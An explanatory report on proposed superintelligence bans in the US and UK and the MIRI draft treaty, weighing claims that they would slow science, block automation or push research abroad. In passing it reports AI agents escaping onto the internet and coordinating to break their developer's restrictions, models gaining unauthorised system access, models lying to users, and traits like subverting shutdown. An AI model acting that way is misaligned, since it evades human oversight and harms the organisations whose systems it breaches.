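# Would a ban on superintelligence slow science, block useful automation and drive research underground?

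## The proposed bans and the three objections

A superintelligence ban would make it illegal to build artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. No country has enacted one, but campaigners and researchers have published several proposals since October 2025, and legislators introduced bills in the United States Congress and the British Parliament in September 2026. Critics say a ban would slow science, forgo the gains from automating work, and drive AI research abroad or into secrecy.

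Supporters want a ban because they believe that nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people, and that losing control of one could cause human extinction. They also believe that AI companies will not stop on their own because each feels compelled to keep up with its competitors, as the Labour peer Lord Hunt argues in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*.

### What the terms mean

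Definitions of superintelligence vary. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the think tank behind the best-known call for a ban, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, according to Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, since it only has to be about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) treats both as theoretical, but some developers think they are close to AGI or have already reached it. When OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A law banning only superintelligence would leave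 AGI legal, unless it defined superintelligence broadly enough to include AGI.

These definitions depend as much on the range of tasks a system can do as on how well it does them. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures or playing chess, and it can outperform every person at that task without being superintelligent. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so it can lose that status within a year as better models appear.

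Supporters of a ban often use "tools" to mean AI that assists people under their direction, rather than AI that acts autonomously in their place. A tool in this sense can be general as well as narrow. A chatbot that drafts a letter on request is a tool, even though it can also write code and answer medical questions. The distinction between tools and autonomous AI matters for the science and automation objections because supporters promise to keep the tools, while critics doubt that a law can separate the two.

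A ban also differs from a pause and from safety regulation. A pause ends on a set date or when a condition is met, while a permanent ban stays in force until the legislature repeals it. Safety regulation lets development continue but attaches duties to it, such as testing, incident reports or official approval before release. News coverage tends to conflate the three. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, objects to this in the case of Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman who asked for all three at once after the November 2026 elections. A pause would at most delay discoveries, while a permanent ban could prevent them unless researchers found another way to make them.

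Regulation can be light or heavy. According to the news site Common Dreams, two other members of Congress introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act on the day the American sponsors announced their ban. The act would have a federal standards institute publish voluntary guidelines for companies that deploy AI agents. A law requiring a government licence for every new frontier model would be heavier, and developers waiting for a licence might experience it as a pause.

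### The proposals

In October 2025, FLI published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed safely and keep the technology under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon.

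The conditions make this prohibition something between a permanent ban and a pause. Russell denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a demand for adequate safety measures. But the statement has no test for either condition. It leaves open whose agreement would amount to a consensus, and whether a poll, an election or a referendum would establish public support. If nobody can tell when the conditions are met, the ban may never be lifted.

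In an opinion poll that FLI released with the statement, 64% of Americans said that developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, claimed that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have got this figure by subtracting the 5% who favoured the unregulated status quo, but people can dislike the status quo without wanting a ban.

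In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, turned the general demand into a draft international agreement that includes a system for inspecting the computing hardware needed to develop AI. The two bills of September 2026 start with national law instead and leave an international agreement for later.

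Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the American bill on 3 September. Sen. Bernie Sanders’ office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, pointed to an incident in July, when more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. The sponsors unveiled the bill itself on 23 September. It combines all three kinds of measure:

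- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, a category in which the sponsors include any system able to overthrow governments or disempower humanity;
- a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence has rules in place;
- government approval, after the pause, before a company may deploy an advanced model.

Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Casar told reporters that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. A day earlier, President Donald Trump had told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil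 Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026).

The bill has some support within the AI industry, and not all of the industry's critics back it. A researcher on OpenAI's safety staff and a software engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group called the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but declined to back the ban because he wanted "a more measured approach".

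The British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September, under a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to make the case for a new law. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence and create powers to monitor and restrict what leads up to it. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government refused to support the bill.

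### Where the two bills stand

Neither bill is close to becoming law. The American one is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House of Representatives. Landes reports that both are in committee. They will lapse when the present Congress ends. Sanders plans to revive the legislation when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The Democrats won both chambers in November, which improves the odds of a hearing, but Trump could still veto the bill.

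Sobel's bill was scheduled for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, on 13 November. Bills of this type seldom pass, even when few people object, because Parliament gives them so little time. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* expected this one to go little further without government support. MPs probably did not debate it that day. On 18 November, Davies (2026) announced in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, would lead the first debate of its kind.

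Burnham has since moved towards regulation and an international accord. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a 10 Downing Street release of 1 December 2026, describes his plan for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries. The plan has four guardrails: people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check the developers' work, and the public can trust that AI serves good ends. None of these forbids building superintelligence, though a strict reading of the first might come close.

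### What the critics claim

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has made the fullest case against a ban. In December 2025 he argued in the magazine *The Dispatch* that prohibiting advanced AI would "halt scientific progress", and he pointed to the breakthroughs that AI is already driving in medicine, materials science and climate research. He prefers incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems. He objects partly on principle, arguing that a free country should not outlaw the pursuit of knowledge, and that objection would stand even if a ban prevented no discoveries. The rest of his case is a prediction that depends on three conditions. The ban must stop developers from building certain systems, those systems must be ones that would have made or sped up discoveries, and scientists must have no other way to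 get the same results in reasonable time, whether through narrow AI, existing models or their own work.

Castro's examples only partly support the middle link. They come from present-day AI, which he describes as powerful tools and not autonomous threats, whereas the FLI signatories want to prohibit something that does not yet exist. To use these examples against a ban, a critic must show either that future discoveries depend on systems above the forbidden line or that the line will fall lower than supporters intend. Del Schlangen argues the second in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), saying that AI already in use has, by the sponsors' own account, the traits the American bill would ban. The argument has some merit. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics",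 such as the capacity to deceive people. But he said in the same conversation that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs from the technology.

The objection about automation has the same form. In his response to the Sanders-Casar bill in September 2026, Castro said that more capable AI could improve productivity, lower costs for American families, and speed up medicine and science. ITIF published this as its official position. The argument is that a ban would keep better systems off the market, so firms would continue to do by hand or with weaker software what those systems would have done more cheaply. Output would then be lower and prices higher than they might have been.

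Here the two sides disagree about values as well as consequences. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, objects to AI "designed to replace people". In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), Sobel similarly wants AI that raises productivity and improves public services, but not autonomous systems that outcompete people at most valuable work. Critics count the replacement of costly labour as a gain that a ban would forfeit, while many supporters count at least some of it as a harm that a ban would prevent, so estimates of lost output can inform the argument but cannot settle it.

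Castro also speaks of "banning advances in artificial intelligence", which describes the bill's pause better than its permanent ban on superintelligence. The pause covers advanced models in general and would end once the new department had its rules and review process in place. The loss to science and productivity would depend on how long that took. If the department never finished, the pause would become the permanent ban on progress that critics describe, without Congress having voted for one. The ban on superintelligence has no end date but would cover fewer systems, at least if the drafters define it narrowly.

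The remaining objection is that a ban would push research beyond its reach, where oversight would be lost. Critics apply this argument to at least three situations. Researchers and investors might leave a country that has a ban for one that has none. A company or government might continue in secret, where neither inspectors nor outside scientists can examine what it is building. Or rivals abroad might continue their existing work, without any laboratory having to relocate. Castro makes this last argument, saying that China "will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does" and that an American ban would therefore give China a lead without reducing the danger.

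Castro's argument applies most strongly to a ban that only one country adopts. The sponsors of both bills anticipated this argument and want their governments to pursue international agreements. Sanders and Casar would also add export controls. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause until such an agreement exists. An agreement would weaken the argument about China if China joined and complied. It would also make secrecy a larger part of the problem, because a state that has signed a prohibition but still wants the technology has a reason to hide its work.

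The three objections partly conflict. Those about science and automation assume that a ban stops the work, while the one about displacement assumes that the work continues elsewhere. If Chinese laboratories produced new medicines and sold them abroad, American patients might lose little from an American ban, whatever happened to American companies. But the objections can all be partly true. A ban might end open research while military or clandestine research continued without publishing its results, and critics would then be right about the loss of both benefits and oversight.

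## How the wording of a ban decides which AI it stops

How much a ban would slow science or block automation depends first on which systems it covers. Drafters have tried banning systems that reach a certain level of ability, training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing power, and systems whose developers have not yet proved them safe. These designs can treat the same chatbot or biology model differently, even when all of them are called superintelligence bans.

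### Banning by capability

The Sanders-Casar bill defines the AI it would ban by ability, and its sponsors changed that definition within three weeks of announcing the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from 3 September, applied the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and to systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September, they described its target as AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", according to their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

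The word "match" would extend the ban to AGI, and so arguably to OpenAI's Astra. "Exceeds" would allow more systems, but neither version specifies which humans to compare them with. A court might find that a frontier model already outperforms a typical adult in most academic subjects, but the same model would probably be legal if the court compared it with the best specialist in each field.

Because of the phrase about easy modification, a company that publishes a model for anyone to download would also have to predict what strangers could turn it into. The model could be illegal because of an upgrade that the company never made.

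The widest part of the bill is its ban on "precursor" characteristics. The text defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six of them, according to Reason. The list includes the ability to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- get around restrictions in order to hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
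- deceive people;
- modify its own functions.

In the statement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announcing the bill, the sponsors also named the ability to subvert shutdown commands as grounds for banning a system.

A system would be illegal if it had any one of the listed traits. The prohibition covers developing, possessing, funding and deploying such a system, and Reason reports that deployment includes internal use. A company could not keep one for its own researchers, a university could not keep a downloaded copy, and a charity could not pay for the work.

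The penalties make the vagueness a bigger problem. Besides prison terms, the bill includes what its sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and ends its business for good. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer often learns what a model can do only by testing it after training, and by then may already have committed the offence of developing a banned model. Cautious companies would probably stay well short of the legal limit, and the ban would then stop some research that the law allows.

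The pause on advanced AI is a separate measure, and its scope is unclear because the sponsors' one-page summary gives no threshold for what counts as advanced. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the new department before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call.

Like the American bill, ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* covers precursors as well as superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, describes the target as swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. He adds that the ban is not about AI in general, which he considers vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness. No existing system fits his description, but the power to restrict precursors could extend much further, depending on what counts as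 a precursor.

### Does the American bill cover today's models?

Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would ban AI already in use. The argument relies on the sponsors' press release of 23 September, in which they claimed that current models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursors.

The argument is strongest for hacking and deception. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents compromised the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, as MeriTalk reports. Deception is more common. The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), says that current models tend to lie to their users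 despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. If a ban covers any system that can deceive people, it could outlaw most of the chatbots now on sale.

Many current models "automate" AI research if the word means doing part of the work, as Schlangen reads it, but none do if it means doing all of it. The *Technical primer* published on 30 November by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, describes AI agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. But people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The evaluation group METR likewise found that AI cannot yet make major, fully autonomous contributions to the key stages of training, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*.

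A model can also meet the description by greatly accelerating the research, which is an easier test. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Anthropic defines "dramatic" acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as the plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared METR's estimate with this definition. She works at METR but was giving her personal view, and she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. A court that accepted that AI had doubled the speed of research would find it hard to rule that AI had not greatly accelerated the research.

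However, the acceleration depends on the laboratory as well as the model. Anthropic's researchers have large numbers of chips and know how to divide their work among AI agents. A hospital that uses the same model to summarise patients' notes is not accelerating AI research. But the bill's test depends on what a system can do, so on a literal reading the hospital would still be deploying a prohibited system. A clause written for a handful of AI laboratories could therefore affect the businesses and scientists who are their customers.

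The sponsors do not seem to want this result. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and under the one-page summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could keep a model after removing the banned capability. Removal may be difficult, because a model that can write software for simulating chemical reactions can usually write software for training another model. The developer could train it to refuse requests for AI research, but it may still have the capability, and users regularly find ways around refusals.

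Schlangen is therefore probably right that a literal reading would cover today's frontier models and the chatbots that run on them. It would not cover systems that recognise speech or predict the shape of a protein, which have none of these traits in any ordinary sense. The drafters could remove much of the uncertainty by exempting models already in use and by setting a threshold for each trait, such as how much a model must improve an untrained person's chances of making a weapon.

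### The "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement

Casar now seems willing to start with a smaller bill. In an interview released on 11 November, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican support. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the bill he had introduced with Sanders. According to Reason, that bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it.

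AI companies do not agree on what counts as self-improvement either. Some count any contribution AI makes to improving a model, while others count only work that AI does fully autonomously, according to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told CityNews that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. A law that adopted the broader definition would ban AI companies, and perhaps university departments that train models, from using coding assistants.

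The AI Security Institute uses the term only for full automation, with no human intervention. A law with that definition would affect nothing that exists today. It would also be easy to evade, because a company could employ someone to approve each step, even if that person didn't understand what they were approving.

Lawmakers could try to limit the share of the research that AI leads. Anthropic puts this share at 26% for Claude, counting work in which it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. But Anthropic calculates the figure itself, and a legal limit would need a measure that every company applied in the same way.

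A well-drafted skinny bill would hold back science and industry much less than the full one. Chatbots, biology models and office software would stay legal, and companies could continue to train larger models with human researchers in charge. Better general-purpose models would probably arrive later than they would without the bill, and the delay would grow with the share of research that AI could have taken over.

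### Limiting training compute

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would count the arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a system, so nobody would have to judge how intelligent it is. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which they call the Strict Threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The limits apply to new training, so people could continue to use existing models, including those trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

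A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins. For most language models the estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token the model processes in training. Making a prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

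A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would be about the size of the larger Llama 3 model that Meta released in April 2024. Training it would take 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about six times the Strict Threshold. To comply, the developer could keep all the text and shrink the model to about 11 billion parameters, or keep the 70 billion parameters and cut the text to about 2.4 trillion tokens. With today's methods, either change would produce a weaker model.

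For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula should count only the parameters used for each token. The base model of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, reasonably close to the 4 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues cite for the finished model. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give an answer about 18 times too high.

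Scher and colleagues estimate that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody thinks that this model or DeepSeek-R1 is superintelligent, yet the draft would ban training another model at that scale. The drafters chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because they think a limit set too high would be far worse than one set too low. They also want to stop progress before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research, which could happen well before superintelligence.

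Critics who suspect that a superintelligence ban would also stop much weaker systems are therefore right about this draft. The draft openly accepts that the agreement would forgo beneficial AI capabilities and impose losses on industry and financial markets. People could keep the AI tools they have now, but developers could not make better ones by training at larger scale.

A compute limit also permits more capable models over time, because as algorithms become more efficient, developers get more capability from the same number of operations. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2030 could be much more capable than one trained with that amount today. This would reduce the loss to science, but it would also weaken the ban. In response, the draft agreement would also restrict research on better training algorithms and let the coalition of governments change the thresholds. If both measures worked,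 legal models would stay roughly as capable as they were when the agreement began.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on specialised material, would be largely unaffected if the law counted only the operations in the new training run. A laboratory that fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on one billion tokens of its own notes and results would use about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the same formula, less than a twentieth of the level at which monitoring begins. If the law also counted the operations used to train the original model, the laboratory would be over the Strict Threshold before it started.

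### Where the biology models fall

A limit on operations applies whatever a model is for, so some scientific models exceed it and others don't. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, falls far below it. The formula for language models fits AlphaFold 2 badly because the system reuses its parameters many times on each protein, but the hardware gives an upper bound. DeepMind trained it for about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's AI processors, which at full speed could have performed about 7.5 × 10²¹ operations in that time. The final training run would therefore have needed no approval under the MIRI draft. AlphaFold 3 took more computing power and probably falls in the monitored range.

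The larger biology models exceed the Strict Threshold. EvolutionaryScale, which developed the protein model ESM3, reported about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the biggest version, 7% above the threshold. The largest version of Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. The formula gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the threshold. A smaller Evo 2, with 7 billion parameters and trained on 2.4 trillion letters, comes to about 10²³ FLOP and would need approval.

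Researchers could continue to use all of these models because they already exist, but the ban would restrict their successors. EvolutionaryScale could have complied by training ESM3 slightly less, and few biologists would have noticed the difference. Researchers could not train a model with ten times the compute of Evo 2, and would need much more efficient methods to match the performance of such a model.

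As Scher and colleagues summarise it, the prohibition applies to AI training runs in general, with no separate threshold for narrow models. Governments could add an exemption for models that learn only from biological sequences. Such a model cannot write software or plan a cyberattack, so a higher limit for it would do little to bring superintelligence closer. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the developer was training the model it had declared.

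The American bill would affect biology models for another reason. A model that handles only proteins or DNA, however large, does not exceed human performance across most domains. But it might help someone design a biological weapon, which is one of the precursor traits, and the bill's sponsors warn in their press release that AI can create never-before-seen viruses. Evo 2's developers tried to reduce this danger by training the model without data on viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. It is unclear whether that would satisfy a court, because other researchers could add the missing data later. A small biology model could therefore be legal under the MIRI draft and illegal under the American bill, while the reverse could be true of a large but harmless one.

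### Requiring proof of safety

The remaining design requires developers to prove that a system is safe before building it. FLI's statement of October 2025 roughly follows this design, since it would not lift the prohibition without scientific agreement on safety. Aguirre has proposed wording for a ban based on proof of safety. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, prefers Aguirre's wording to the Sanders-Casar definition.

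Requiring proof of safety, rather than banning a capability, mainly changes who loses when the evidence is unclear. Under a capability ban, a prosecutor would normally have to show that a system had crossed the line, so doubt would favour the developer. If the law requires proof of safety, doubt keeps the system off the market. There is plenty of doubt at present. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would behave in situations unlike its training. The AI Security Institute warns that faster AI research could outpace the ability to measure what models can do and to test safeguards.

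No general-purpose model now on sale could meet a strict standard of proof. Drafters would therefore need to specify which developers must provide proof, or the law would ban most existing AI along with superintelligence. They would have to return to ability or compute to decide whom to include. A vague boundary would do less harm than under the capability ban, though, because a company unsure whether the law applied could submit its evidence and wait for a decision instead of risking prosecution and dissolution.

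For superintelligence itself, the required proof may be impossible to obtain. A drug company can test a new medicine on volunteers before a regulator decides whether to approve it. But an AI developer could not test a superintelligence without first building one, which the law would forbid. The evidence would have to come from theory and weaker systems, so scientists might never agree that it was enough.

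Proof is more practical for scientific tools. The developer of a protein model could document its training data, show that the model only processes proteins, and let outside experts test whether it helps with weapons. If the regulator worked quickly, this design might hinder science less than the other two. The American bill would use a similar design for advanced models below superintelligence, by requiring companies to get approval for them after the pause.

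### Five activities under the three designs

The table compares how each design would treat five activities. The last column assumes that the law requires proof only for new general-purpose systems more capable than those already on sale.

| Activity | Capability ban (Sanders-Casar bill) | Compute limit (MIRI draft) | Proof of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using today's chatbots | The sponsors intend to allow most AI, but a literal reading of the precursor traits could ban many chatbots | Legal | Legal |
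| Fine-tuning a chatbot for laboratory work | Legal if neither the original nor the new version has a precursor trait | Legal without approval in most cases, because the runs are small | Legal unless it makes the model more capable in general |
| Training a large biology model | Illegal if the model could help design biological weapons; otherwise legal unless the pause covers it | Needs approval above 10²² FLOP; illegal above 10²⁴ without an exemption | Legal |
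| Training a new frontier model | Illegal during the pause; afterwards needs an approved plan and must have no precursor traits | Illegal above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal until the developer proves it safe |
| Running an AI system that does AI research autonomously | Illegal | The compute limit does not cover running an existing model, but the draft's separate research restrictions would forbid work on frontier AI | Illegal for a new system until the developer proves it safe; existing systems could continue |

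## What science would lose

Science would lose little under a ban if most AI discoveries came from narrow models such as AlphaFold, which drafters could exempt fairly easily. It would lose more if discoveries came from frontier models, whose successors all three ban designs would restrict. Both kinds of model have produced results since 2025, but AI companies announced the most striking ones themselves, and outside scientists are still checking many of them.

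### What narrow AI has delivered

A protein's function depends largely on its shape. Biologists once worked out these shapes one protein at a time, often taking months or years for each. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the shapes biologists had already measured, then used it to predict more than 200 million others and put the predictions in a free database. In November 2025 the company said more than three million researchers in over 190 countries had used AlphaFold. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

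Many of those three million may have looked up only one protein, so discoveries that depended on the predictions are better evidence. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR gene editing, led a search for unknown relatives of Cas13, an enzyme that bacteria use against viruses. Biologists usually find related enzymes by comparing genetic sequences, but this works badly when the sequences have become very different. Doudna's team also compared the shapes that AlphaFold 2 predicted, which the Innovative Genomics Institute says was key to finding previously unknown Cas13 enzymes. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* reports that her team has also used AI to design a new protein that binds and cuts DNA.

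Medical discoveries have to meet a harder test, which is whether patients get better. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine developed it, using specialised AI software to choose the protein for the drug to block and to design the molecule. Xu and colleagues (2025) reported the phase 2a trial in *Nature Medicine*. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting.

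The trial mainly tested safety. Between 72% and 83% of patients on rentosertib had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on the placebo, and some stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day, and fell by 20.3 ml in the 17 on the placebo.

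That difference of about 119 ml is encouraging but uncertain. The published 95% confidence intervals run from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the 60 mg group and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for placebo. If the two groups are independent, the interval for the difference is roughly −11 to 248 ml, which includes zero. Only a larger and longer trial can show whether the drug works. But Insilico got this far with a new drug aimed at a new target without needing a frontier model.

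Narrow AI does best when a field has plenty of data and a clear way to score predictions. Biologists had spent about fifty years depositing protein structures in a public archive before DeepMind trained AlphaFold on them. Nobody has a similar archive showing why drugs that work in mice fail in people. A general model might help more with such problems, because it can read scattered papers and suggest what to measure next.

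### What general models have added in mathematics

Mathematics provides the critics' best evidence, because nobody has to run an experiment and computers can check many of the proofs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built a test from 68 unsolved problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each AI model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

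OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while four other models, including the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Astra solved three more when Epoch AI gave it larger budgets and repeated attempts. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384. But Epoch AI could not tell in advance which attempts would succeed, and it spent more than $220,000 on all the attempts, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

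These scores probably understate what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in May, the written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of these solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

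In that release, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it has not made public. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results worth publishing into 372 families, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The results include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions.

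Mathematicians have only begun to check the manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three of them after a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

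About 42% of the AI's main results have a version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Even if only those held up, well over a hundred results would probably remain. But Lean cannot show that a result is new or important, and someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians were asking.

OpenAI's record on novelty is mixed. In October 2025 one of its managers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only found existing solutions that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The company later reported results on long-standing problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used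 ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. This means that human mathematicians were closer to the answers than OpenAI suggested, though it doesn't make the proofs wrong.

Even if many of their results turn out to be wrong or borrowed, general models are now doing a lot of original mathematics. Until recently, specialised systems led the field. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with two systems built for mathematics. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal standard with general language models.

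A ban confined to superintelligence would not have stopped OpenAI from building the model behind the October release, because nobody has shown that the model outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. A compute limit as low as the one in the MIRI draft almost certainly would have, and a pause on advanced AI might have, depending on when it began. Critics can use these results against either measure. To use them against a ban on superintelligence alone, they have to argue that more capable models would do much better, which the recent trend in mathematics makes plausible.

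The benefit to other sciences is less clear. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that AI's mathematical ability could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering, but this is still a prediction.

### General models in the laboratory

In September 2026 Anthropic announced its first biological discovery by Claude, in a post titled *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. About 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme. They picked 20 to study further, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed a row of short DNA repeats beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, which scientists also first noticed as an oddity in bacterial DNA. Human scientists did the laboratory work.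 They do not yet know what the system does, and other scientists have not reviewed the results.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme at the centre of the system. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to recognise the wider system around it, including the repeats and a second protein.

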